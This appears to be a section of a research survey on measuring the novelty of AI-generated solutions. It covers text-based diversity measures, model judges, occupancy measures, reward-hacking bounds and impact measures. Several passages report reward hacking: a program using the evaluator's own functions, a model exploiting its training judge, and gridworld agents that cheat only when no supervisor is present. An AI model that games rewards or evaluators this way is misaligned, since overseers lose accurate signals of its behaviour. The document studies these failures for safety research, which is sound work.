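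The tour distance ignores the starting city and the direction of travel. In a 60-city tour, replacing two links gives a distance of 2/60, or about 0.03.

The bin-packing distance measures behaviour less reliably. A rule scores every available container and puts the item in the one with the highest score, so only the top choice affects the packing. If one rule scores three containers 3, 2 and 1, and another scores them 1, 0 and −1, both choose the first container, yet their distance is 0.62. Two rules that score a pair of containers (10, 9.9) and (9.9, 10) choose different containers, but their distance is almost zero.

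Average novelty did not predict final performance. Across 119 combinations of model and task, it accounted for about 0.1% of the variation, whereas the quality of the solutions a model produced without search accounted for 10.3%. The best single predictor, at 19.8%, was the breakthrough rate, the share of rounds that improved on the best solution so far. Some of that relationship is inevitable, because a run can only improve through breakthroughs.

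Novelty had a small association with breakthroughs within a round. When a round's candidates had an average spread, a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty went with a 0.07-standard-deviation increase in the breakthrough rate. The association weakened as the spread increased, and by the fitted equation it vanishes at about 0.8 standard deviations above the average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that novelty helps when a search is already concentrated on a promising region. Novelty did not significantly predict breakthroughs in the next round.

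The study tests whether novelty helps a search, not whether a novelty score is accurate. A good measure should give all rare plans high novelty scores, including late check-in, which would do very well on the recorded wait, and the many others that would do badly. Zhang and colleagues also measured novelty against each run's own history, so their results do not show how rare any solution was for the base model.

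### What a descriptor requires

A behaviour descriptor needs a solution that can be run and a way to record the relevant part of the run. Code often meets both conditions. A plan for a clinic needs a simulator, and the simulator has to represent patients waiting outside, or late check-in will look like a real reduction in waiting. BehaveSim also needs intermediate solutions to compare, so it doesn't work for an algorithm that produces its answer in one step.

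Programs that use random numbers may behave differently each time they run. Zhang and Lu suggest either fixing the random seed, which makes results repeatable but may bias the comparison, or running each program many times and comparing the distributions of intermediate solutions, which takes more computation.

Behaviour that the descriptor doesn't record has no effect on the novelty score. Sakarvadia and colleagues caught a program using the evaluator's functions, which could look ordinary if the descriptor recorded only its answers. Recording which functions a program calls would expose it, but a researcher would have to suspect this kind of trick to include function calls in the descriptor.

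### Filling the archive with the base model's answers

In novelty search, the archive contains earlier results of the same search, so a solution's score depends on when the search finds it. The first late check-in plan would score high and the fiftieth close to zero, although the base model is no more likely to propose late check-in than before. The changing archive is therefore a disadvantage when measuring distance from a base model, but *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* argues that it helps the search by keeping its solutions capable of producing new behaviour.

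Suppose the descriptor is the number of minutes between arrival and check-in. The base model's plans give about 2 minutes. Early on, a search finds late check-in and refines it for many rounds, so the archive fills with plans that give about 30 minutes. The final plan gives 31. Its novelty is about 1 minute relative to the archive and about 29 minutes relative to the base model's plans. The first number measures how much the latest rounds changed the plans, and the second measures how far the whole search moved from what the model would have proposed unaided.

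To get the second number, a researcher would fill the archive with the base model's answers to the original task and add nothing from the search. The number of neighbours, k, then determines how common a strategy must be before it stops scoring as novel. With 1,000 samples and k = 15, a strategy that appears in 1.5% of them has about 15 close neighbours in the archive, so another example of it would score near zero. If the strategy appears only once, the distances to the other 14 neighbours keep the score high. With k = 1, a single appearance would be enough to bring the score near zero.

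Zhang and Lu's modified FunSearch nearly has such an archive, because it starts with 100 programs sampled from the model. But the search adds its own programs to the same islands, and every two hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. Keeping a separate copy of the original 100 would preserve a reference set, though a small one.

Collecting a larger set means running every sample, and many may fail. Zhang and Lu discard programs that crash or take too long, which is reasonable for a search but would make a reference set represent only the model's working programs. If one sampled program in ten works, working examples of a strategy found in 1% of the working programs make up 0.1% of all the model's answers. Leaving out the failures would make the surprisal of producing such an example 2.3 nats too low.

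## Whether text-based measures track strategy and survive optimisation

Word overlap, embedding distance and model judges all take a solution's text as input. For such a measure to track strategy, its score must change when the approach changes but not when only the wording does. Researchers usually test this by checking whether the measure can tell two solutions apart. This test does not show whether either solution is rare for the base model.

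Lee and colleagues used mathematics problems to run some of the most detailed tests of whether measures can distinguish between approaches. They wanted to measure what they call "approach-level diversity", the variety of strategies among correct solutions to the same problem.

### Agreement with human readers

The researchers first collected human judgements on 80 pairs of correct solutions that open models had written to 20 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. For each problem, they chose two pairs that they thought shared an approach and two that they thought did not. Seventeen annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, labelled the pairs without seeing the researchers' labels.

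Two annotators judged each of the 80 pairs and agreed on 64 of them (80%). Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so even trained readers often disagree about what counts as the same approach. The researchers settled the 16 disputed pairs themselves.

A model judge, GPT-5.2, matched the resulting labels on 85% of the pairs. It made two errors on the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed, and disagreed with the researchers on ten of the 16 disputed pairs. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also scored 85%, but made seven errors on the clear pairs and five on the disputed ones. Two judges with the same overall accuracy can therefore differ in what they count as a different approach.

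The judge is instructed to merge solutions when a distinction is ambiguous, because earlier versions had split solutions over notation and formatting. That suits a study of diversity, but it could hide a rare strategy by merging it with a common one. A false-match rate of 3%, the judge's overall error rate on the clear pairs, would keep the estimated surprisal of any strategy below about 3.5 nats.

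### Why word overlap and embeddings fail

Lee and colleagues compared the human labels with embedding distance and with bigram distance, which is the share of two-word sequences that two solutions do not have in common. Both measures sometimes put solutions with the same approach far apart and solutions with different approaches close together. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic but did the algebra differently, while a third used another method in notation similar to the second's. The first two solutions were further apart than the second and third on both measures.

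One cause is shared scaffolding, the content that most correct solutions to a problem include whatever their approach, such as restated conditions, routine set-up and the format of the answer. To measure it, the researchers calculated the share of correct solutions that contained each word of a solution, then averaged these shares. The median across problems was 61.2%. On problems above the median, both measures were much worse at separating approaches, because only a small part of the text revealed the approach. In the clinic example, the scaffolding would be the remarks about queues, busy hours and text messages that nearly every plan contains.

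Paraphrasing causes the opposite error. The researchers reworded solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. Even after these light rewrites, solutions with the same approach were further apart than original solutions with different approaches. Changing the whole presentation as well, such as from compact to verbose, made little further difference.

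### From one approach to several

For a larger test, Lee and colleagues selected 469 MATH problems for which GPT-5.2 could list at least three distinct approaches that a small model could carry out. Three base models with 8 to 32 billion parameters wrote solutions, and the GPT-5.2 judge sorted the correct ones by approach. Each trial compared two sets of four solutions, where one set covered one more approach than the other. A measure passed the trial if it gave the set with more approaches the higher diversity score.

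They tested five measures: bigram distance, embedding distance, Self-BLEU (which also measures word overlap), the share of distinct equations, and reasoning path divergence. For the last, a language model lists the steps of each solution and an embedding model compares them. All five did well at telling one approach from two, but much worse at telling two from three or three from four. The pattern held for other embedding models, for sets of six solutions, and for harder problems from OlympiadBench.

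Part of this drop comes from the design of the test. A set of four solutions contains six pairs, and most of the measures average over pairs.

| Comparison | Pairs with different approaches, less varied set | Pairs with different approaches, more varied set |
|---|---|---|
| One approach against two | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Two against three | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Three against four | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

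The difference to detect is four times as large in the first comparison as in the other two, so a measure that tracks the approach only loosely could pass the first and fail the others. A measure that reliably separated same-approach from different-approach pairs would pass all three.

Comparing pairs directly avoids this complication and better matches a novelty score, which compares one found solution with individual answers from the base model. The researchers checked how often a pair with different approaches was further apart than a pair with the same approach. Embedding distance did worst for all three base models. Bigram distance did best for two of them, and the more elaborate comparison of reasoning steps was no better. Overall, the measures did about as well as in the one-against-two test, but results varied widely between problems.

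The classes also seem to matter in practice. In a separate experiment, models solved problems by following set plans, with the same number of answers spread over one, two or four approaches. With 16 answers from GPT-4o-mini, the chance of at least one correct answer rose from 83.9% with one approach to 89.2% with four. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 answers rose from 58.1% to 64.9%.

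### Training for textual variety

A measure that works reasonably well on ordinary output may stop working once a model is trained to score well on it. Lee and colleagues tested this by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on MATH problems. They used ordinary RLVR and three methods that also reward diversity. DQO rewards differences between the embeddings of a model's answers. One version of DIVER rewards differences in wording, and another rewards equations that no other answer contains.

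After each model had trained for 100 steps, the GPT-5.2 judge counted the approaches in the model's correct solutions to 150 problems. The table gives the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions. Pass@1 is the success rate with one attempt, measured on OlympiadBench.

| Training | 3B: pass@1 | 3B: approaches | 7B: pass@1 | 7B: approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 2.30 | 19.1% | 1.96 |
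| Ordinary RLVR | 27.8% | 1.79 | 37.1% | 1.76 |
| DQO, embeddings | 26.5% | 1.85 | 31.9% | 1.51 |
| DIVER, wording | 28.2% | 1.52 | 38.4% | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 1.88 | 39.4% | 1.57 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than its base model, and the diversity rewards did not clearly help. Across three random seeds at 3 billion parameters, the diversity methods averaged 1.61 to 1.75 approaches, compared with 1.71 for ordinary training, and the differences were within the variation between seeds. Claude Sonnet 5's counts also showed a decline in all the 3-billion-parameter models. But they placed the equation version of DIVER last, whereas GPT-5.2's counts placed it first among the trained models, so the counts are better evidence of the general decline than of which method did best.

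DIVER did maintain the textual variety it rewarded. To find out where that variety came from, the researchers split the average textual distance between solutions into two parts:

D = α × D_same + (1 − α) × D_different,

where α is the share of pairs with the same approach, and D_same and D_different are the average distances within and between approaches. Between steps 25 and 100, D rose, and 80.6% of the increase came from growth in D_same. The model had mostly learned to write the same approach in more ways. The equation version showed a similar pattern, with equations becoming more varied among solutions that shared an approach but hardly changing in sets that mixed two approaches.

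A search that keeps the candidates with the most unusual text could similarly fill its archive with rewordings, and their rising novelty scores would look like progress.

### Training on a judge's score

Model judges recognise approaches better than word overlap does, so their verdicts could be used directly as a reward. Lee and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the training judge. The judge grouped a model's correct answers to each problem by approach, and each answer in a group of n received a diversity reward of 1/√n, a smoothed version of that, or 1/n. In Uniqueness-Aware RL, Hu and colleagues also gave more weight to approaches that few answers share, and they reported higher pass@k.

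The researchers then counted approaches with both the training judge and GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. All these runs used the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Pass@1 | Approaches, training judge | Approaches, held-out judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 27.8% | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Reward of 1/√n | 29.7% | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Smoothed reward | 29.4% | 1.79 | 1.50 |
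| Reward of 1/n | 29.5% | 1.71 | 1.49 |

With the 1/√n reward, the number of approaches fell by 18% according to the training judge and by 38% according to the held-out judge. Ordinary training, with no reward for diversity, reduced it by 16% and 22% respectively. The diversity reward therefore left less variety than ordinary training by the held-out judge's count. A developer who saw only the training judge's scores would have missed this, because two of the three reward methods scored level with or slightly above ordinary training.

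Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit the training judge's particular preferences. The gap between the judges supports this, since it appeared within the first few steps and only in models trained on the judge's score. However, people had checked GPT-5.2 only on solutions from base models, and its accuracy may differ on text from a model trained to satisfy another judge.

The researchers note that they tested only small to medium-sized models on mathematics problems with definite answers, and tested the judge reward at only one model size. They offer no general method for preserving approaches during training. Accuracy also improved slightly in their experiments, so the results do not contradict the gains that Hu and colleagues reported, but they show that a model can solve more problems while using fewer approaches.

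### Algorithms in contest programs

Similar difficulties arise with code. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) presents a collection of 7,623 programming-contest problems, each with two human-written C++ solutions chosen to use different algorithms. Jangra and Muresan needed a measure of algorithmic similarity that took little compute to choose the solutions and to score models.

Jangra and Muresan compared three kinds of measure on 700 pairs of programs. The first represents each program as a dependence graph, which records how its statements control and pass data to one another. The second is embedding distance, using two models for code, CodeXEmbed and Jina. The third uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a judge. They also fine-tuned both embedding models on 14,195 pairs that larger models had labelled.

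The reference labels were the majority verdicts of six commercial language models. Each measure's score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that it rates a randomly chosen similar pair as more alike than a randomly chosen different pair, and guessing gives 0.5. The dependence graph scored 0.577. CodeXEmbed scored 0.686, about the same as the small judge. Fine-tuning raised CodeXEmbed to 0.727, the best result, so the researchers adopted that version.

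Three of the six models that supplied the reference labels had also labelled the training data, so some of the improvement may come from learning those models' preferences. Jangra and Muresan collected no new human labels, because an earlier study, *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* (2025), had found that people agreed much less when programs differed by more edits. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, fell from 0.58 for programs that differed by 100 to 500 edits to 0.25 for larger differences. Two solutions in the new collection typically differ by at least 1,800 edits.

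An outside check used the 30 hand-made pairs of Python programs from Zhang and Lu. The fine-tuned model gave an average similarity of 0.87 to differently written programs that take the same steps, and 0.65 to programs that reach the same result by different steps. This gap of about 0.23 was nearly three times as large as before fine-tuning. But BehaveSim, which runs the programs, had a gap of 0.54. For Jina, fine-tuning narrowed the gap from 0.14 to 0.09.

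Lookalike programs remained a problem. These pairs have similar code but take different steps and return different results, like the tour programs that pick the nearest or the farthest city. They scored 0.85, almost the same as the rewritten programs. Jangra and Muresan give these pairs less weight because their measure assumes that both programs are correct. Contest programs meet that condition, but a search may compare incorrect programs.

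They used the fine-tuned model to compute a Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different solutions in a set. It ranges from 1 for identical solutions to n for n solutions with nothing in common. Human solutions to the test problems scored 14.27 on average, and 50 samples from the most varied of 24 language models scored 4.84. But the typical problem had only about 25 human solutions, and these seem unlikely to contain 14 different algorithms. The score probably also reflects coding style, which varies more between people than between samples from one model.

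In another part of the study, Jangra and Muresan came closer to measuring rarity by counting how many of a model's solutions were close to each of the two human solutions to a problem. The models tended to use whichever approach was more common among people, with an average correlation of 0.695. In a separate test, they labelled each solution with its programming paradigm, such as simulation or dynamic programming, and identified the model's default. Without instructions, the models' solutions matched the other paradigm 15.4% of the time. Asking for that paradigm by name raised the share to 34.7%.

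These counts estimate how often a model produces something like a particular solution, which is what strategy probability requires. They are too coarse to measure very rare strategies, since a paradigm that a model produces 15% of the time is fairly common, and a paradigm is a much broader class than an algorithm.

### Improbable prompts and improbable words

*Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026) tested whether unusual prompts lead to more novel ideas. It compared typical requests, pairs of distant concepts, elaborate improbable contexts and two partial versions of those contexts. Claude Opus 5 developed each prompt into an idea, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated how much the idea added to its nearest known equivalent. Each kind of prompt produced about 15 ideas.

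Ono Filho measured a prompt's improbability by its perplexity and by its embedding distance from 10,000 ordinary instructions. Neither measure was noticeably related to the novelty ratings, with correlations between −0.2 and 0.2. Typical prompts did at least as well as every kind of improbable prompt, and an effect seen in an earlier pilot of eight did not recur. The sample is too small to rule out a modest relationship. If the analysis pooled all roughly 75 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.2 would be compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.4. The two Claude models may also be biased toward the same kinds of ideas.

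The test concerns the probability of the prompt, so it does not show whether an improbable solution is likely to be novel. A second experiment changed the output instead, using a sampler that favoured candidates far from the recent context in embedding space whenever the model was moderately uncertain about the next token. At the strongest setting, the share of four-word sequences in the output that were missing from the training corpus rose from 21.5% to 45.5%.

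The change had no detectable effect on ideas. Judges scored open-ended text about the same with and without it, though Ono Filho estimates that the test would have missed a difference of half a point on a ten-point scale. On a bin-packing task, the best programs from both samplers only matched a standard method. That comparison measures quality, so it doesn't show whether the programs used different strategies.

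The study also found that a judge can mistake repetition for novelty. In its main experiment, a base model wrote long texts, and the researcher inserted a sentence every few hundred tokens to change the subject. The model often responded by copying passages it had written earlier. The judge saw only the preceding 600 tokens, so it rated a copy as surprising when the original was further back. A judge that rates how novel an answer is relative to a base model could make the same mistake if it saw too few of that model's answers.

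### Novelty in the eyes of experts

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of model judges with experts on the novelty of research ideas. The researchers extracted the research puzzle and background from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses from these. They asked each preprint's authors to rate five of the hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty and other qualities, and 6,749 scientists supplied 25,139 sets of ratings.

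Three model judges then rated the same hypotheses with the same instructions. None correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability of being true, even when it could search the literature. The judges gave most ideas similar scores, slightly above the middle of the scale. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found a related bias in models using a five-point scale, which mostly chose 3 or 4 and avoided calling an idea "not novel".

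Asking which of two hypotheses is more novel avoids identical scores. On 5,000 pairs, the best of three judges agreed with the scientist about novelty 61% of the time. The other two agreed 55% and 53% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The judges' verdicts sometimes changed when Bao and colleagues rephrased the question without changing its meaning. A 14-billion-parameter model they trained on the scientists' ratings did better, agreeing 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. For comparison, peer reviewers of the same conference papers agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers was better.

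In a smaller test, *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared research questions written by GPT-5.5 with questions from published papers. Two experts and two model judges decided which question in each of 50 pairs was less obvious. The two experts agreed on 60% of the pairs and the two judges agreed on 52%, but agreement between an expert and a judge was as low as 22%. The judges had consistently given the model-written questions high marks for novelty.

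*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It tested a judge on 98 ideas in language research and found a correlation with experts comparable to that in earlier work, which reported 0.42 between model and human and 0.41 between humans. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because the paper measures the judge against combined expert scores but measures experts against one another individually. A judge's performance may also depend heavily on the set-up. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six judges and found that small changes to the prompt caused large swings in accuracy, especially on ideas written by language models. Of two judges, the one that was steadier on human ideas failed on generated ideas. Checking a judge only on human work could therefore give false confidence in using it during a search.

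Bao and colleagues also tested several measures that do not use a judge, including n-gram novelty, embedding distance and perplexity. They computed each hypothesis's perplexity, given the background and puzzle, under four base models of about 7 billion parameters. The four models' scores agreed closely with one another, but their average had little or no correlation with the scientists' novelty ratings. This cannot be because a long text diluted a rare choice, since the hypotheses were only one to three sentences long. Differences in wording may be part of the reason.

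A deeper reason may be that the scientists' ratings and rarity under a base model have different reference points. The scientists rated a hypothesis as less novel when it resembled their own published ideas, regardless of how often a base model would propose it. Even a perfect measure of rarity under the base model could therefore disagree with the scientists.

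## Measuring distance in outcomes

The same plan can have different outcomes, so its text alone doesn't show what will happen. "Ask patients to wait outside" could lead to ten minutes in a sunny courtyard or an hour on an icy pavement. To measure distance in outcomes, a researcher identifies the states of the world a found solution leads to and measures how far they are from the states the base model's own proposals would produce.

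The main reason to measure distance in outcomes is that harm occurs in the world, however the plan is written. A small change in what an agent does can also lead to a very different state, especially if the agent repeats it many times or nobody can undo its effects. Most research on this uses agents in simulated environments and compares an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) with a base policy, which plays the same role as the base model.

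### Occupancy measures

A policy's occupancy measure records how much of its time it spends in each state, taking each action, with later moments counting for less. For a policy π, a state s and an action a,

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × E[Σ γᵗ × 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)], where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The function 1(…) equals 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at time t, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over many runs. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight falls over time, and the factor 1 − γ makes all the shares add up to 1. A state's total share is the sum of the shares of all the actions in that state.

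Suppose an agent manages a clinic's appointments, and each day the clinic is open, overbooked or closed. On an open day, the agent can book normally, which keeps the clinic open, or double-book, which leaves it overbooked the next day and closed for good after that. If the agent double-books on 0.1% of open days, the clinic is still open on day t with probability 0.999ᵗ. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the open state's share of the discounted state distribution is 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91%.

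| State | Share if the agent double-books on 0.1% of open days | Share if it double-books on 1% of open days |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 90.99% | 50.25% |
| Overbooked | 0.09% | 0.50% |
| Closed | 8.92% | 49.25% |

Both policies book normally on at least 99% of open days, and the KL divergence between their choices on an open day is only 0.014 nats. Yet the closed state's share is more than five times as large under the second policy.

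The chi-squared divergence is another way to compare two distributions:

χ²(μ‖ν) = Σ (μ(s) − ν(s))² / ν(s).

Dividing by ν(s) makes the divergence large when μ often visits states that ν rarely visits. With the 0.1% policy as ν, the divergence between the two columns is about 2.0, of which the closed state contributes 1.8. The chi-squared divergence between the policies' choices on an open day is only 0.08.

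One can also compute an occupancy measure for a single found plan by simulating what happens when someone follows it. The base model's occupancy measure is the average over the plans it might propose. Suppose the found plan is late check-in, which leads to states that no other plan reaches, and the base model proposes it one time in a million. The found plan then visits those states a million times as often as the base model's plans do on average, and the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures is 13.8 nats, which is the surprisal of the strategy. But to estimate this directly, a researcher would have to sample and simulate millions of plans.

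### A bound on what can go wrong

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use occupancy measures to study reward hacking. Designers often train a system on a proxy reward because they cannot specify the true reward exactly. *Correlated Proxies* defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Under the paper's definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

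In one of their simulations, a policy controls a few cars in traffic, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The optimised policy permanently stops a car on a slip road, which lets motorway traffic move faster but traps everyone behind the stopped car.

Another simulation shows why the comparison covers states as well as actions. A policy gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. The optimised policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy, so their dose distributions look similar. But the patients' typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

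Their main theorem limits how badly optimising a proxy can go:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Each gain is the new policy's improvement in a reward over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The correlation between the proxy and true rewards is r, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's occupancy measure from the base policy's. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. A proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.125.

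The proof puts both rewards on the same scale and subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in the occupancy measure can shift the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ².

The theorem covers only policies that stay within states and actions the base policy sometimes visits, and its guarantee is weak for policies that rely on ones the base policy visits very rarely. For the one-in-a-million strategy above, χ² is about a million. With r = 0.8, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds 600 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are environments where a policy could improve both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

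Developers usually penalise divergence between action distributions instead, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such penalties give no comparable general guarantee. Their result covers KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and many others, averaged over time and scaled by any increasing function. For every such penalty, some environment has a policy that scores higher than the base policy on proxy reward minus the penalty but earns less true reward.

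The proof uses an action that puts the agent permanently in a bad state. With γ = 0.99, for example, the base policy takes this action 1% of the time it is available, and the other policy takes it 2% of the time. This difference raises the share of time spent in the bad state, within that part of the environment, from half to about two-thirds. Moving γ closer to 1 makes the difference in actions, and therefore the penalty, as small as needed.

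The theorem is about averages, and a limit on total divergence is stricter. The discounted total of the KL divergences between action distributions is at least as large as the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. In the clinic example, the total is 0.71 nats and the divergence between occupancy measures is 0.56 nats. This supports Cohen and colleagues' advice to limit total KL divergence instead of divergence per token.

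### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the theory by training policies on proxies with several kinds of penalty. Occupancy measures are hard to calculate exactly, so they trained a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and used its output to estimate the ratio between the measures.

Besides traffic and glucose, the environments were a simulated pandemic, a chatbot, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In the pandemic, the proxy left out the political damage caused by restrictions. In the grid, the proxy also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered from there. For the chatbot, a small model of human preferences supplied the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward.

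The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher values are better, and values for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
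| Penalty on actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Penalty on actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on states, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Penalty on states, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| Penalty on states and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Penalty on states and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
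| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Penalising states and actions together did better than penalising actions alone in the four environments other than the chatbot, with either divergence. The difference was clearest for glucose, where the action-only penalties left patients slightly worse off than the base policy did. Penalising states alone gave less consistent results, and the chi-squared version did worse in traffic than either action-only penalty.

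These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, which a developer who needs a proxy usually can't do. The experiments also test whether a penalty protects the true reward, not whether distance between states matches anyone's judgement of novelty. A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains against the worst true reward consistent with the proxy and reports better worst-case performance and stability.

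### Chatbots and agents

Laidlaw and colleagues report no separate results for penalties on states in the chatbot experiment because the two kinds of divergence are equal for a single reply. They treat the prompt as the state and the whole reply as the action, and the episode ends after that reply. The policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive, so the occupancy measures can differ only in the replies.

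The equivalence also holds for KL divergence if each token counts as a separate action. The state is then the text so far, which is also how *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) defines it for text generation. Only one sequence of tokens can produce a given state, so the probability of reaching it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The KL divergence between occupancy measures therefore equals the discounted sum of the divergences at each token.

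An occupancy measure of this kind is a token-space measure. The plain and archaic wordings of late check-in lead to different states, even though neither has affected a patient yet. The measure captures outcomes only if its states describe the world that the text acts on.

One kind of divergence can then be large while the other is small. A software agent can delete a file with any of several commands, which differ as text but leave the computer in the same state. Changing one character in a command might make it delete a whole folder. In a long conversation, the next state also depends on how the user replies. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ as developers train models on tool use and multi-turn conversations, but they did not test this.

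The earlier formula split KL divergence into a strategy part and a wording part. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) applies the same split to outcomes by grouping an agent's responses by the state they lead to. The strategy part then becomes the divergence between the distributions of next states. If the reward depends only on the state reached, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the base model's distribution of responses within each group, so the total divergence measures only the change in outcomes.

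### When no penalty strength works

A penalty on distance from a base policy can work only if it is strong enough to stop reward hacking and weak enough to permit real improvements. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) used four small gridworlds to test whether such a strength exists.

In Box Moving, the agent should push a box up, but it can collect a false bonus by repeatedly pushing the box down. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato, and in Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable.

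For each gridworld, they trained three policies. A cautious policy learned in a version without the opportunity to cheat and then stopped learning. A hacking policy learned from the observed reward, and an intended policy learned from the true reward. They scored each as

observed return − λ × distance from the cautious policy's occupancy measure,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. They then checked whether any positive λ ranked the intended policy above both of the others.

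This can fail. Suppose the cautious, intended and hacking policies have observed returns of 10, 14 and 30, and the intended and hacking policies are at distances of 2 and 5 from the cautious one. The intended policy beats the cautious one only if λ is below 2, and beats the hacking one only if λ is above about 5.3, so no value of λ makes it score highest. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 12, the intended policy would score highest for any λ between 1.6 and 2.

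The table shows the share of ten training runs in which a suitable λ existed. "Soft" policies choose actions with higher estimated values more often. "Mostly greedy" policies act at random 5% of the time and otherwise choose the action with the highest estimated value.

| Policies and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
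| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In three of the gridworlds, no strength worked in any run with soft policies, with either distance. Results for mostly greedy policies were mixed, except in Rocks and Diamonds, where no strength worked in any run.

Opryshko and colleagues only ranked policies they had already trained. Training a policy with the penalty might have produced an acceptable compromise, but they didn't try it. They also ran the test to support their own alternative method. Still, better estimates of distance wouldn't remove the limitation they found, because distance from a base policy measures how much behaviour has changed, not whether the change is good or bad.

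The base policy probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier tomato results. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then added a 10% chance of a random action, so good behaviour was already close to it. Opryshko and colleagues' cautious policy had learned in a modified environment and still had more to learn. A search that finds a much better solution than the base model's is more like the second case, because a good solution may have to be far from the usual ones.

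### Impact measures

AI safety researchers have also compared outcomes to prevent side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. An impact measure calculates how far an agent's actions have moved the world from a baseline. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017 that the baseline be the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start.

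*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures impact by the options an agent removes. In its simplest form, the measure is the share of all possible states that are reachable from the baseline but not from the current state. In the clinic with three states, all three are reachable from "open" but only one from "closed", so closing an open clinic has an impact of 2/3. Overbooking has an impact of 1/3, because the clinic can't become open again. A related measure, attainable utility preservation, is based on how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. *Low impact agency* (2023) treats both as cases of one general formula.

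The stepwise version compares each action with doing nothing from the previous state onwards. If the comparison were instead with doing nothing from the start, an agent might complete its task and then undo the benefits to bring the world back towards that baseline.

The natural baseline for novelty would be the outcome of the base model's own plans. Introducing booked appointments changes a clinic considerably compared with doing nothing, but it is an ordinary proposal. The silent teacher in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues behaved unusually but would have little impact by the same comparison.

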